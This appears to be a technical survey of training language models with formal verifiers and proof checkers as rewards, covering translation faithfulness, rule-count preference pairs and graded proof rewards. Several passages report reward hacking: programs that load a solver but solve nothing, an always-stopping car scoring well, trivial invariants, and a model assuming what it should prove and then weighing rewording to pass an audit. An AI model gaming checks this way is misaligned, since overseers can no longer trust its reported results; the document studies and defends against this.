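Some outputs need no translation. If a model writes a Dafny program, a Lean proof or a plan in a fixed notation, the checker reads exactly what the model wrote. When the answer follows a strict template, an ordinary parser can extract the formal part. Koh's team used one to extract the conditions that describe a program's slowest inputs.

Free prose is harder to translate because a language model usually has to interpret it. In the driving experiment, for example, a model had to turn English instructions into state machines. The checker verifies the translation, so its verdict applies to the original text only if the translation preserves the meaning. Some developers therefore now include the translation's faithfulness in the reward.

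Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train models to solve logic puzzles by writing a program that passes the puzzle's conditions to a solver. Each puzzle asks whether all its conditions can hold together. Suppose that either Ann or Bob came to a party, but not both. If a means that Ann came and b that Bob came, the correct formula is

(a or b) and not (a and b).

A model that overlooks "but not both" in "a or b, but not both" will write only "a or b". The solver can satisfy this formula as well as the correct one, so the model answers "yes" in both cases, and a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish the wrong translation from the right one.

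The creators of these puzzles began with random formulas and had a language model describe each condition in English. The original formula is therefore available during training, along with a list that matches its variables to the people and objects in the story. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to the original, as it did for Koh's team. For "a or b", it would find the case in which both Ann and Bob came, so the formulas are not equivalent. The reward has four parts:

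- 0.1 for an answer in the required format;
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer;
- 0.1 if the last solver program runs and uses the solver assigned for that puzzle;
- 1 if the formula in that program is equivalent to the original.

A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" receives an average reward slightly below zero for its answers, so it does better to admit uncertainty. A faithful formula receives the same reward as a correct answer.

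Sun and Meel tested the effect of this last part by removing it. With the full reward, a model with 9 billion parameters answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. Without the reward for equivalence, accuracy fell to 91.2% and the share of equivalent formulas to 80.6%. The larger drop in equivalence suggests that the model reached many correct answers through incorrect formulas. It also learned to write programs that loaded Z3 and printed a message but solved nothing, which was enough to earn the 0.1 for a working program. The full method also improved results on other kinds of puzzle, from 33.9% for the untrained model to 59.9%.

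This reward needs the correct formula in advance. Puzzle generators can supply it, but no such formula exists for most requests people write in ordinary language.

### How AIProver scores meaning

AIProver, built by Jana and colleagues, translates theorems and their proofs from English into Lean. Two correct translations can use different names or list their assumptions in a different order, so comparing the text would reject many good answers. During training, a program instead tries to prove that the model's statement of the theorem and a reference statement in Lean imply each other. The reward depends on how many of the two implications the program proves and on whether the model also completed the proof of its theorem.

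| | Neither implication proved | One implication proved | Both implications proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

An output that Lean cannot process earns at most 0.05. In the bottom right cell, the exact reward depends on how close the proof is in length to the reference proof. The correct theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, while a complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30. A reward based only on passing Lean's check would reverse this order.

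The misstated Fermat theorem implies the real one, because a claim about all natural numbers covers the positive ones. The reverse implication fails because the misstated version is false. The statement could therefore earn partial credit of 0.325 for the one implication, but never the reward for a complete proof.

The test has a logical weakness. Any two provable theorems imply each other, because a proof of one can ignore the other. The comparison is informative only because Lean's automatic methods are too weak to prove a hard theorem from scratch. If the theorems are easy, these methods may prove both implications even though the statements are about different things. They may also fail to connect two statements that mean the same thing, causing a false rejection.

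Jana and colleagues also tested the system on 771 theorems that had no public Lean version to compare against, so they used two language models as judges. Each judge compared the Lean statement with a formal reference in another language, and compared an English version of the Lean statement with the original English. A translation passed only if all four comparisons succeeded. The judges can make mistakes, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with the Verus specifications, so these scores are less certain than those from a formal comparison.

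Code that Lean accepts still often fails to state the right theorem. With four attempts per theorem, the coding agent Claude Code produced a file that Lean accepted for 92.2% of the theorems, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. With AIProver as an assistant, the second figure rose to 79.8%. AIProver alone reached 36.7%, compared with 15.7% for the model it was built from. That improvement could come from the new reward or from other changes to the training and the surrounding software, so it does not show how much the scoring of meaning contributed.

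Neither the reward nor the tests measured whether the Lean proof follows the reasoning of the English one. Jana and colleagues left this out because they knew of no reliable way to check it.

### What a Lean proof shows about a prose proof

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) considers a system that receives a theorem and a prose proof and keeps revising its Lean version until Lean accepts it. This procedure tests whether the Lean proof is valid, but not whether it uses the same argument as the prose proof.

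GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the prose proof is still wrong.

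They found similar differences in a much longer proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2026 OpenAI proved that their solutions can break down in finite time. It published the proof both as a prose paper and in Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean results need derivatives up to order m + 5, so they do not establish the lemma as the paper states it. The Lean code also proves a different bound, by a different method, for a later estimate involving pressure.

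These differences do not refute OpenAI's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof contains an error. They argue that checking the code in Lean doesn't establish whether each step of the prose is right, so mathematicians still have to review the prose.

The same gap would affect a model trained to write proofs in prose. If its reward depends on whether a second model can turn the prose into a valid Lean proof, the second model may repair the mistakes, and the first will be rewarded for faulty reasoning. Improving the second model could make this worse, since it could repair more mistakes. A developer can avoid the problem by having the first model write the Lean proof itself and rewarding only that proof.

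### Why no program can guarantee faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The argument starts with a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is basic algebra, but it makes sense only if n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so no such n exists and r is undefined.

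A careless Lean translation hides this problem. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the translation sets n = 0 and r = 1 without an error, and Lean accepts the algebra. A faithful translator would have to notice that r does not exist and decline to translate the passage.

To do this for every such textbook, the translator would have to determine whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. With an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers the halting problem correctly, it could find out whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, because a program that tries every combination of numbers stops exactly when it finds one. The translator could then try n = 0, n = 1 and so on, but this search never ends if every n has a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with the oracle, no other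 method always works either, provided the equations can have at least nine unknowns besides n.

They then build definitions with longer chains of "for every" and "there exists", which produce harder and harder versions of the problem. They base their claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem" on this construction, but the precise result is narrower. It applies to a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none is possible. Such a translator would have to solve problems at every finite level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty, which no program can do.

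The result does not rule out a translator that sometimes returns "I can't tell", or one that states the hidden assumption by translating the remark as "if such an n exists, then…". The second translator adds a condition to the text, but a reader can see it and decide whether it is acceptable. Dafny is useful despite a similar limit because it, too, can leave a case undecided.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how often ordinary translations go wrong. The mistakes in the measurements and examples above were mostly simple, such as a missing condition, "eventually" in place of "always", or a failure to exclude zero. A careful reader could have found them without solving an undecidable problem. Better models and better tests can reduce such mistakes, even though no program can certify every translation.

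Automated checks of meaning can still fail badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. For one book, Meta's paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements, but a user who examined them concluded that none was accurate.

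## Ranking responses by the specifications they satisfy

Yang and colleagues' driving experiment needed both a formal specification and a translated output. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires only a ranking of two responses, so a count of the traffic rules each response obeyed could replace a human preference.

### From driving instructions to a rule count

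One prompt asked for the steps to turn right at a traffic light. Before training, the model answered with five steps: watch the light, move forward if it turns green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if there is no traffic, and turn right if it is safe.

A model checker can't read these sentences, so the same language model rewrites them in a fixed vocabulary of ten statements about the surroundings, such as "car from left" and "pedestrian at right", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. An algorithm then builds a state machine with one state for each step. In the last state of the right-turn example, the car turns if there is no pedestrian on the right and waits if there is one.

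This state machine describes only the car, so people must supply another for the road, using expert knowledge or manuals. Yang and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Three colours that can each be on or off give eight combinations, but only three occur, so the modeller can delete the rest. A cautious modeller can instead keep every combination and let any of them follow any other. This avoids leaving out a possible event but makes the check much slower.

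The program combines the two machines, so the car reacts to the road while the road keeps changing. NuSMV then checks the combination against each of the 15 traffic rules from every starting state of the road. The response's score is the number of rules it satisfies.

### From rule counts to preference pairs

The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the program compares every two of them. Suppose four responses satisfy 9, 11, 11 and 14 rules. The response with 14 beats the other three, and each response with 11 beats the one with 9. The two responses with 11 tie, so the six comparisons give five preference pairs and one tie. A set of m responses gives at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Ten responses to one prompt can therefore yield 45 pairs, although the program has to check only ten state machines.

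Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the training method for human preferences. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ( β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log [π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training assigns to w after the prompt, and π₀(w) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

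At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. With β = 1, the expression in the outer brackets becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The weight on the pair's next update is 1 − σ, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.2 as the model learns the pair.

The method needs no separate reward model because β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] acts as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of earning a high reward without drifting far from the original model. They prove that the probabilities assigned by the model that best meets this goal determine the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the formula compares them.

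The loss doesn't require a person to choose w, but a checker's labels differ from human ones. If people prefer w 90% of the time, the loss on their labels is lowest when σ equals 0.9. A checker that compares the same two scores chooses w every time, so the loss keeps falling as σ approaches 1, and the model can become more and more extreme. The developer has to limit this, for example by stopping training early.

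Standard DPO also has no label for a tie. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added pairs of nearly equal quality to the training data for translation and summarising. The resulting models did worse than models trained only on clear preferences, which supports the common practice of discarding ties. With two modified losses that assign ties a probability, the same pairs did not make the models worse. The driving method has no rule for ties. Discarding them loses little when a program can produce more pairs, but two responses that each satisfy 11 rules may break completely different ones, and a person might clearly prefer one response.

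### Results on the 15 rules

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 3,000 preference pairs. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They saved a copy of the model after every 20 passes through the data, asked each copy for driving instructions and counted how many of the 15 rules the instructions satisfied. The share rose from about 60% (9 rules) to above 90% (about 14 rules). It also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data.

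For the right-turn instructions, NuSMV returned a counterexample in which the car looks left, sees nothing and moves on to the check for pedestrians. The light then turns red again and a second car arrives from the left. The state machine never looks left again, so the first car turns in front of the second. Yang and colleagues argue that a human inspector would be unlikely to notice this case. After training, the model wrote three steps: observe the light, check for a car on the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if there is neither. These instructions satisfy all 15 rules because the car now checks for both at the moment it turns.

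A developer without a road model can use a simulator instead. The car follows the instructions many times in the driving simulator Carla, and a program checks the record of each run against the rules. If 45 of 50 runs obey a rule, the score for that rule is 90%. Yang and colleagues allow responses to be ranked by this percentage instead of by the number of rules they satisfy. Because the percentage covers only the runs that took place, it doesn't prove that the car will always obey the rule. They reported simulator results for five of the rules, and the trained model obeyed each one more often than the original did.

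### Errors from the rewriting step

The right-turn failure probably arose when the language model rewrote the original instructions in the fixed vocabulary. Their last step was "If it is safe, turn your vehicle right." The vocabulary has no word for "safe", and the model rewrote the condition as the absence of a pedestrian on the right. A driver following the original sentence would not turn in front of an approaching car. NuSMV found a real error in the state machine, but the preference label counted it against the original response.

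Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can introduce mistakes. They want training to reduce these mistakes by teaching the model to write steps that are easier to rewrite correctly. This is a sensible goal if a machine will carry out the instructions, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The experiment doesn't separate three possible causes of a higher rule count: better driving advice, the same advice phrased in a way that is easier to rewrite, and a model that has become better at the rewriting.

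A second example, a left turn at a light with a left-turn signal, raises a similar doubt. The original model's instructions were to wait for the signal to turn green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. These fail the rule against turning without a green signal while other cars are near, because the signal can change during the second wait. The trained model's instructions were to stop if the signal is not green and turn if it is. These pass all 15 rules but leave out the oncoming traffic, so a driving instructor might well prefer the original ones. In the road model for this junction, oncoming cars appear only when the signal is not green, so NuSMV never checks what happens if an oncoming driver runs a red light.

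### Rules of unequal importance

Every rule is worth one point, however serious the danger it guards against. Some rules in the appendix's full list also overlap. Rule 5 forbids a right turn when a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. Rules 11 and 15 forbid the same turn when a car is coming from the left, at a light that isn't green and at a stop sign respectively, but rule 5 already covers both cases. Rule 9 forbids any turn when a car is coming from the left.

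Of two responses that differ in one mistake, the first turns right on red in front of a car coming from the left, which breaks rules 5, 9 and 11 and loses three points. The second drives straight ahead on green with a pedestrian in front of the car. If it eventually stops, it breaks only rule 14 and loses one point, so the method ranks it above the first. Rule 1 does not prevent this, because it requires only that the car eventually stop after a pedestrian appears, and stopping after the collision satisfies it.

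Engineers of self-driving cars already had a way to express such priorities. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system used on nuTonomy's cars that ranks rules by priority and measures how badly an outcome violates each one. A program with such a ranking could compare two responses on how well they protect people before considering delays. Yang and colleagues mention this rulebook as a possible source of specifications but don't use its priorities. Someone would still have to choose the order, although giving every specification equal weight is also a choice and is easier to overlook.

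### A car that always stops

Doing nothing can satisfy a set of safety rules. The main text of the driving paper lists five of its 15 rules, and a car that stops and never moves again satisfies all five.

| Rule | Why the stopped car satisfies it |
|---|---|
| 1. After a pedestrian appears, the car eventually stops | It has already stopped |
| 2. No left turn across an oncoming car without a green left-turn light | It never turns |
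| 3. No driving straight ahead unless the light is green | It never drives ahead |
| 4. After a stop sign appears, the car eventually stops | It has already stopped |
| 5. No right turn with a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right | It never turns |

The appendix that Yang and colleagues published contains three rules that the stopped car breaks:

- Rule 7: if a green light or green left-turn light ever appears, the car must at some point do something other than stop.
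- Rule 10: whenever the traffic light is green, the car must later do something other than stop.
- Rule 13: at a stop sign with no car from the left or right, the car must later do something other than stop.

The stopped car satisfies the other seven rules in the appendix, so it scores 12 out of 15, or 80%, on a road with both traffic lights and stop signs. That is higher than the 60% average before training. In the earlier example of four responses, it would rank above the three that satisfy 9, 11 and 11 rules. On a roundabout with no lights or stop signs, rules 7, 10 and 13 never apply, so the stopped car scores 100%.

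The trained model does not seem to have learned to always stop. Both of its published answers have the car turn, and its average of over 90% is above the 80% that a stopped car scores on the combined road model. The simulator results are less reassuring, because they cover only the five rules in the table, and a car that stopped more often could have produced the same improvement.

None of the 15 rules mentions the task, so a car that turns left when the user asked for a right turn loses no points for the mistake. A developer could add a rule that the car must eventually make the requested turn. The sample code in the appendix contains a rule for left turns, G F (action = turn left), but it requires the car to keep making left turns, which is too strong for a single journey. F (action = turn left) would require at least one left turn.

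### What the improvement measures

Yang and colleagues used the same 15 rules to label the training data and to produce the final scores. The results on new driving tasks show that the model did more than memorise answers, but the researchers didn't use new rules to test whether it had become a safer driver in other respects. They accept some overfitting (fitting the training conditions too closely) because they want a specialist model, which they say gives stronger guarantees that responses will meet critical specifications. Training can make a compliant response more likely, but a developer who wants a guarantee still has to check each new response.

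The experiment also had no measure of how often drivers agreed with the ranking by rule count, and no second model trained on the same number of human preferences for comparison. The results show that a program can label thousands of pairs without a person ranking them and that a model can learn from these labels, but not that the labels are as good as human ones.

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) later tested ranking by rule count with DPO on other robots, as a baseline for a new method. The new method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and has language models rewrite the prompt, guided by the share of rules violated. Each robot had 20 tasks, and a score of 1 means that the plans broke no rules.

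| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor delivery robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by rule count, then DPO | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Both models had trained on navigation tasks for the outdoor robot, and the other two robots had new vocabularies and rules. The model trained on ranked pairs lost much more of its score on those two robots, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to the original rules. The tests are small, and the team ran the baseline as a comparison for its own new method, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere.

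### Preference pairs from chip simulation

Simulators used in chip design can produce a more finely graded label. Designers test a chip design with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs, and a tool measures coverage, the share of the design that these inputs exercise. In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two testbenches for each design in a large collection. A program scored each testbench by averaging the percentage of the code that ran, the percentage of its branches that ran, and the percentage of the behaviours listed in the testbench that occurred. The testbench with the higher average became the preferred response, and one that failed to compile lost to one that worked. This produced 182,870 pairs.

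Standard DPO would treat a 50-point gap in coverage the same as a two-point gap. Nadimi and colleagues instead multiply β, which they set to 0.2, by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap. If that number is simply the gap written as a fraction, a pair with 90% and 40% coverage gets a β of 0.1, while a pair with 62% and 60% gets 0.004 and has almost no effect on the model. A developer could weight rule counts in the same way, so that 14 against 9 would matter more than 11 against 9, and ties would have no effect.

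The weighted loss gave higher coverage than standard DPO or training on good examples alone. Nadimi and colleagues' largest model, with 14 billion parameters, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the best of 20 attempts but did worse on average. These results came from training on a private set of better examples. Training on the public pairs worked less well, so the quality of the examples mattered as well as the loss.

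Coverage is weaker evidence than a model checker's verdict. It records that a line of the design ran, but a testbench can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. The label also gives the three percentages equal weight, though one of them depends on a list of behaviours that the language model itself writes, so an easy list can raise the score. Nadimi and colleagues warn that this percentage shows only that the model can write a list that compiles, not that the list is good.

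### Later training on formal verdicts

A simple alternative to ranking is to keep only the responses that pass every rule. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate such responses. Its outputs were short robot programs, which a fixed algorithm can convert into state machines, so no language model had to rewrite them. The rule on pedestrians also became stricter, forbidding the robot to drive at the step after a pedestrian appears, whereas the earlier rule required only that it eventually stop.

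With 100 examples and three driving rules, training raised the chance of a compliant plan to nearly 100%. One worked example in the prompt did equally well without any training. The filter can also discard a lot of information. It would keep none of four responses that satisfy 9, 11, 11 and 14 rules, although ranking them gives five pairs. The trained model also did better on other robots, by an average of 30%. However, one of these was a robot dog whose three rules are all prohibitions, such as not moving when a person is near, so it could satisfy them by doing nothing.

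Other researchers keep the preference pairs but make the rejected responses artificially. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating the objects, starting facts and goals. The preferred response is always a correct reference. A program damages the reference to make the rejected response, and a planner confirms that the damaged version has no solution or only a much worse one. For example, if the program removes the road between two towns from a delivery problem, the truck can't move and no plan exists.

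This design avoids ties, but the artificial mistakes may differ from those a model makes on its own. Training raised the share of readable specifications that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but lowered it from 37.5% to 29.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Jiang and colleagues combined DPO with supervised training on the references and did not report the effect of DPO separately, so the preference pairs may have contributed little to the gain.

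*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) measured the effect of DPO, using Lean's verdicts on tactics, the commands that build a proof. The number of valid tactics did not increase with pairs collected before training. It did increase with pairs collected from the model as it trained, but the model then proved slightly fewer theorems. The researchers suspect that valid tactics in the pairs tended to be longer, which taught the model to write longer tactics that were not necessarily useful.

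## Program verifiers and proof checkers as the reward

Reinforcement learning can use the checker's verdict directly as a score for each response, without turning it into preference pairs. The simplest reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 otherwise, but a model learns little from this when almost every attempt fails. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that give credit for part of a proof. These rewards need extra safeguards because they give a model new ways to earn credit it doesn't deserve.

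### Reward for accepted proofs only

Developers of theorem provers adopted the all-or-nothing reward early. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. As Tan recounts, both AlphaProof and DeepSeek's open DeepSeek-Prover models learned from Lean's checks of their own proof attempts, without human labels. The gains from reinforcement learning could be small. With 32 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal languages, DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5 proved 48.2% before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after it.

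Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to improve on this result in *Leanabell-Prover*. They gave two existing provers with 7 billion parameters more supervised training, which included examples of a model finding and correcting a mistake in its own proof, and then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 complete proofs of each theorem, and Lean checked them all. A proof earned a fixed reward if Lean accepted it and a fixed penalty if it had an error or timed out. Warnings about unnecessary steps did not affect the reward.

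| Starting model | Original score on MiniF2F | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5 | 48.2% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Goedel-Prover | 57.6% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Reinforcement learning added less than two points in each case. It also weakened the self-correction that the models had learned from supervised examples. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their starting models were too weak to benefit more. The best provers now exceed 90% on MiniF2F, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, though the training method is still widely used.

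### How GRPO compares attempts

Zhang's team trained with GRPO, so each proof's reward counted only relative to those of the other attempts at the same theorem. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the *advantage* of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. Every step in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a good step in a rejected proof becomes less likely along with the mistake. Feedback on individual steps can reduce this problem.

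Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 32 proofs, with a reward of 1 for each accepted proof and 0 for each rejected one. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so each accepted proof has an advantage of about 3.9 and each rejected one about −0.26. If Lean accepts 16 of the 32, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a common one. When there are only two possible rewards, their exact values don't matter, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels their size. A penalty of −5 for failure gives the same advantages as a reward of 0.

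If Lean rejects all 32 proofs, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the theorem. This happens often on hard tasks. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has an 85% chance of failing every attempt in a group of 8, and a 52% chance in a group of 32. The model also learns nothing when every attempt in a group succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this waste by training only on theorems that their model had already proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. The filter keeps most groups useful, but it removes theorems the model cannot yet prove.

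### Partial credit for a failed proof

Another option is to use a program verifier's list of unproved obligations, which distinguishes a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one. Ma and colleagues based their reward on this list.

Their model works as an agent, with up to 20 turns to check its program, read the errors, run the code and submit new versions. Its best submission counts. In one task, code generation, the model receives a specification and writes both the program and its *proof annotations*, such as loop invariants. In the other, annotation repair, it receives a correct program and writes only the annotations.

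The score starts from the five kinds of obligation that the team distinguishes. For each kind c, let N_c be the number of obligations that the task requires and e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports. The share proved is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The *obligation ratio*, written Ω, is a weighted average of these shares:

Ω = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c).

Both sums cover only the kinds of obligation that occur in the task. The weights w_c differ between the two tasks.

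| Kind of obligation | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions at calls | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety, such as array bounds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Invariants | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Postconditions matter most in code generation because they specify what the program should do. In annotation repair, the program is already correct, so a postcondition fails to verify only because an invariant is missing or wrong.

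Take a code-generation task with three postconditions, two safety conditions and one termination condition. The model submits a program for which the verifier cannot prove one postcondition or the termination condition. The shares proved are 2/3, 1 and 0, so

Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67.

The weights can change which of two programs scores higher. A second program that stays within its array bounds and always stops, but for which the verifier can prove none of the postconditions, scores 0.43. With equal weights it would score 0.67 and the first program 0.56, so training would favour the program that does less of what the specification requires.

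Suppose the model makes four attempts at this task and all of them fail. The first is the program that scored 0.67. The second has one proved postcondition and one proved safety condition, so it scores 0.33. The other two do not compile, so they score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.28.

| Attempt | Obligation ratio | Advantage | Advantage with a pass-or-fail reward |
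|---|---|---|---|
| One postcondition and termination unproved | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One postcondition and one safety condition proved | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The graded reward makes an otherwise useless group of programs useful for training by strongly reinforcing a program that is still unproved and possibly wrong. Partial credit therefore helps only if programs with more proved obligations tend to lead towards complete proofs, though a particular high-scoring program may not lead to one.

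### Obligations the model cannot choose

If the model could decide what it had to prove, it could easily exploit partial credit. For example, it could add ten loop invariants that are just "true", which always hold, and get credit for ten proved obligations. Ma and colleagues prevent this by fixing every obligation count N_c before the model writes anything. For code generation, they count the obligations in the specification with the program bodies removed. The model's own annotations can help prove these obligations, but they don't count as obligations themselves and earn no credit.

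A specification doesn't include the intermediate facts that a proof needs, which annotation repair has to supply. The team therefore adds *hidden probes*, taken from the annotations of a reference proof that the model never sees. In the array search from the start of this report, the reference proof contains the invariant that no element before position i equals x. A program inserts this statement at the start of the loop in the model's version, and the verifier tests whether the model's own invariants prove it. If the model wrote only that i stays between 0 and n, the probe fails.

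The probe has to be inserted as a separate assertion. If it were inserted as another invariant, the verifier could assume it for one pass of the loop while proving it for the next, so the probe would be used in its own proof. The team tested this with programs whose annotations were deliberately empty. These programs passed most of the probes inserted as invariants, and the pass rate was about a third as high when the probes were separate assertions.

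Some reference annotations follow from the program and specification alone, so a model could earn credit for them without doing any work. The team removed these annotations, which made up about two thirds of the total on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. This left most DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes, so the probes add detail to the reward mainly on harder tasks.

### The integrity audit and the final score

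A model can also get its program accepted by changing what the verifier checks. It might weaken a postcondition or make the verifier assume the statement it is supposed to prove. An audit checks every submission for both, and its result overrides the verifier's.

One part of the audit compares the submitted specification with the original. Reformatting or reordering independent clauses is harmless, but deleting a clause, weakening a postcondition or adding a precondition counts as a failure. The other part searches for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, ignoring any that the task's author already included.

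The score of a submission is

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V.

A is 1 if the model changed the specification, and P is 1 if it used a forbidden command. V is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds nothing wrong. Each is 0 otherwise.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Submits a complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proves a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
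| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

A complete proof scores 3 in code generation but can score less in annotation repair, where a valid proof may use a different approach from the reference and leave some probes unproved.

The bonus of 2 matters once any attempt in a group succeeds. If the scores are 3, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the advantages are about 1.7, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.8. The attempt that scored 0.67 had an advantage of 1.5 when every attempt failed, but training now makes it less likely. Training therefore strongly reinforces partial proofs only when no attempt in the group succeeds.

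The penalties were needed because, before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. In one training episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and inserted an assumption to close the gap, so the verifier accepted every obligation. The audit replaced the bonus with a penalty. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

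By the end of training, audit failures were close to zero for the largest model on DafnyBench. The audit can compare specifications exactly because the correct one is known, but its search for forbidden commands finds only those on its list. Neither check helps if the task's own specification is too weak.

### Results with the graded reward

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Besides DafnyBench, they used SWE-Proof, which pairs 500 real issues from Python projects with formal models of the behaviour a repair should produce. The proofs cover these formal models rather than the projects' own code, for which the team ran a separate experiment. They used three other suites, based on the programming benchmark HumanEval, only for testing.

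The table gives the share of test tasks that the 35-billion-parameter model completed to the satisfaction of both the verifier and the audit.

| Test | Code generation, before and after training | Annotation repair, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 66.1% → 93.5% | 67.4% → 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof | 56.3% → 100% | 3.1% → 68.8% |
| HumanEval in Dafny | 67.9% → 92.4% | 54.5% → 70.0% |
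| HumanEval in Nagini | 40.7% → 54.4% | 23.1% → 36.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | 17.2% → 36.6% | 9.5% → 13.1% |

The Verus result is the most demanding test of transfer, because the model's training included neither Rust programs nor that verifier. The model's success at Verus code generation more than doubled. The improvement on Verus repair is small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for the two Nagini gains is also fairly weak.

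The most useful comparison changes only the reward. The same model reached 71.0% on DafnyBench code generation with a score of 1 for a sound proof and 0 otherwise, and 93.5% with the graded reward, a difference of about 28 of the 124 test tasks. With supervised training on the reference solutions, it reached 53.2%, which is worse than with no training. Ma's team suggests that finished proofs give a model examples of success but not of how to recover from an error. The reinforcement-learning runs gave practice in recovery. On SWE-Proof repair, the share of episodes that ended in success after a failed first submission rose from 9.1% early in training to 48.8% late.

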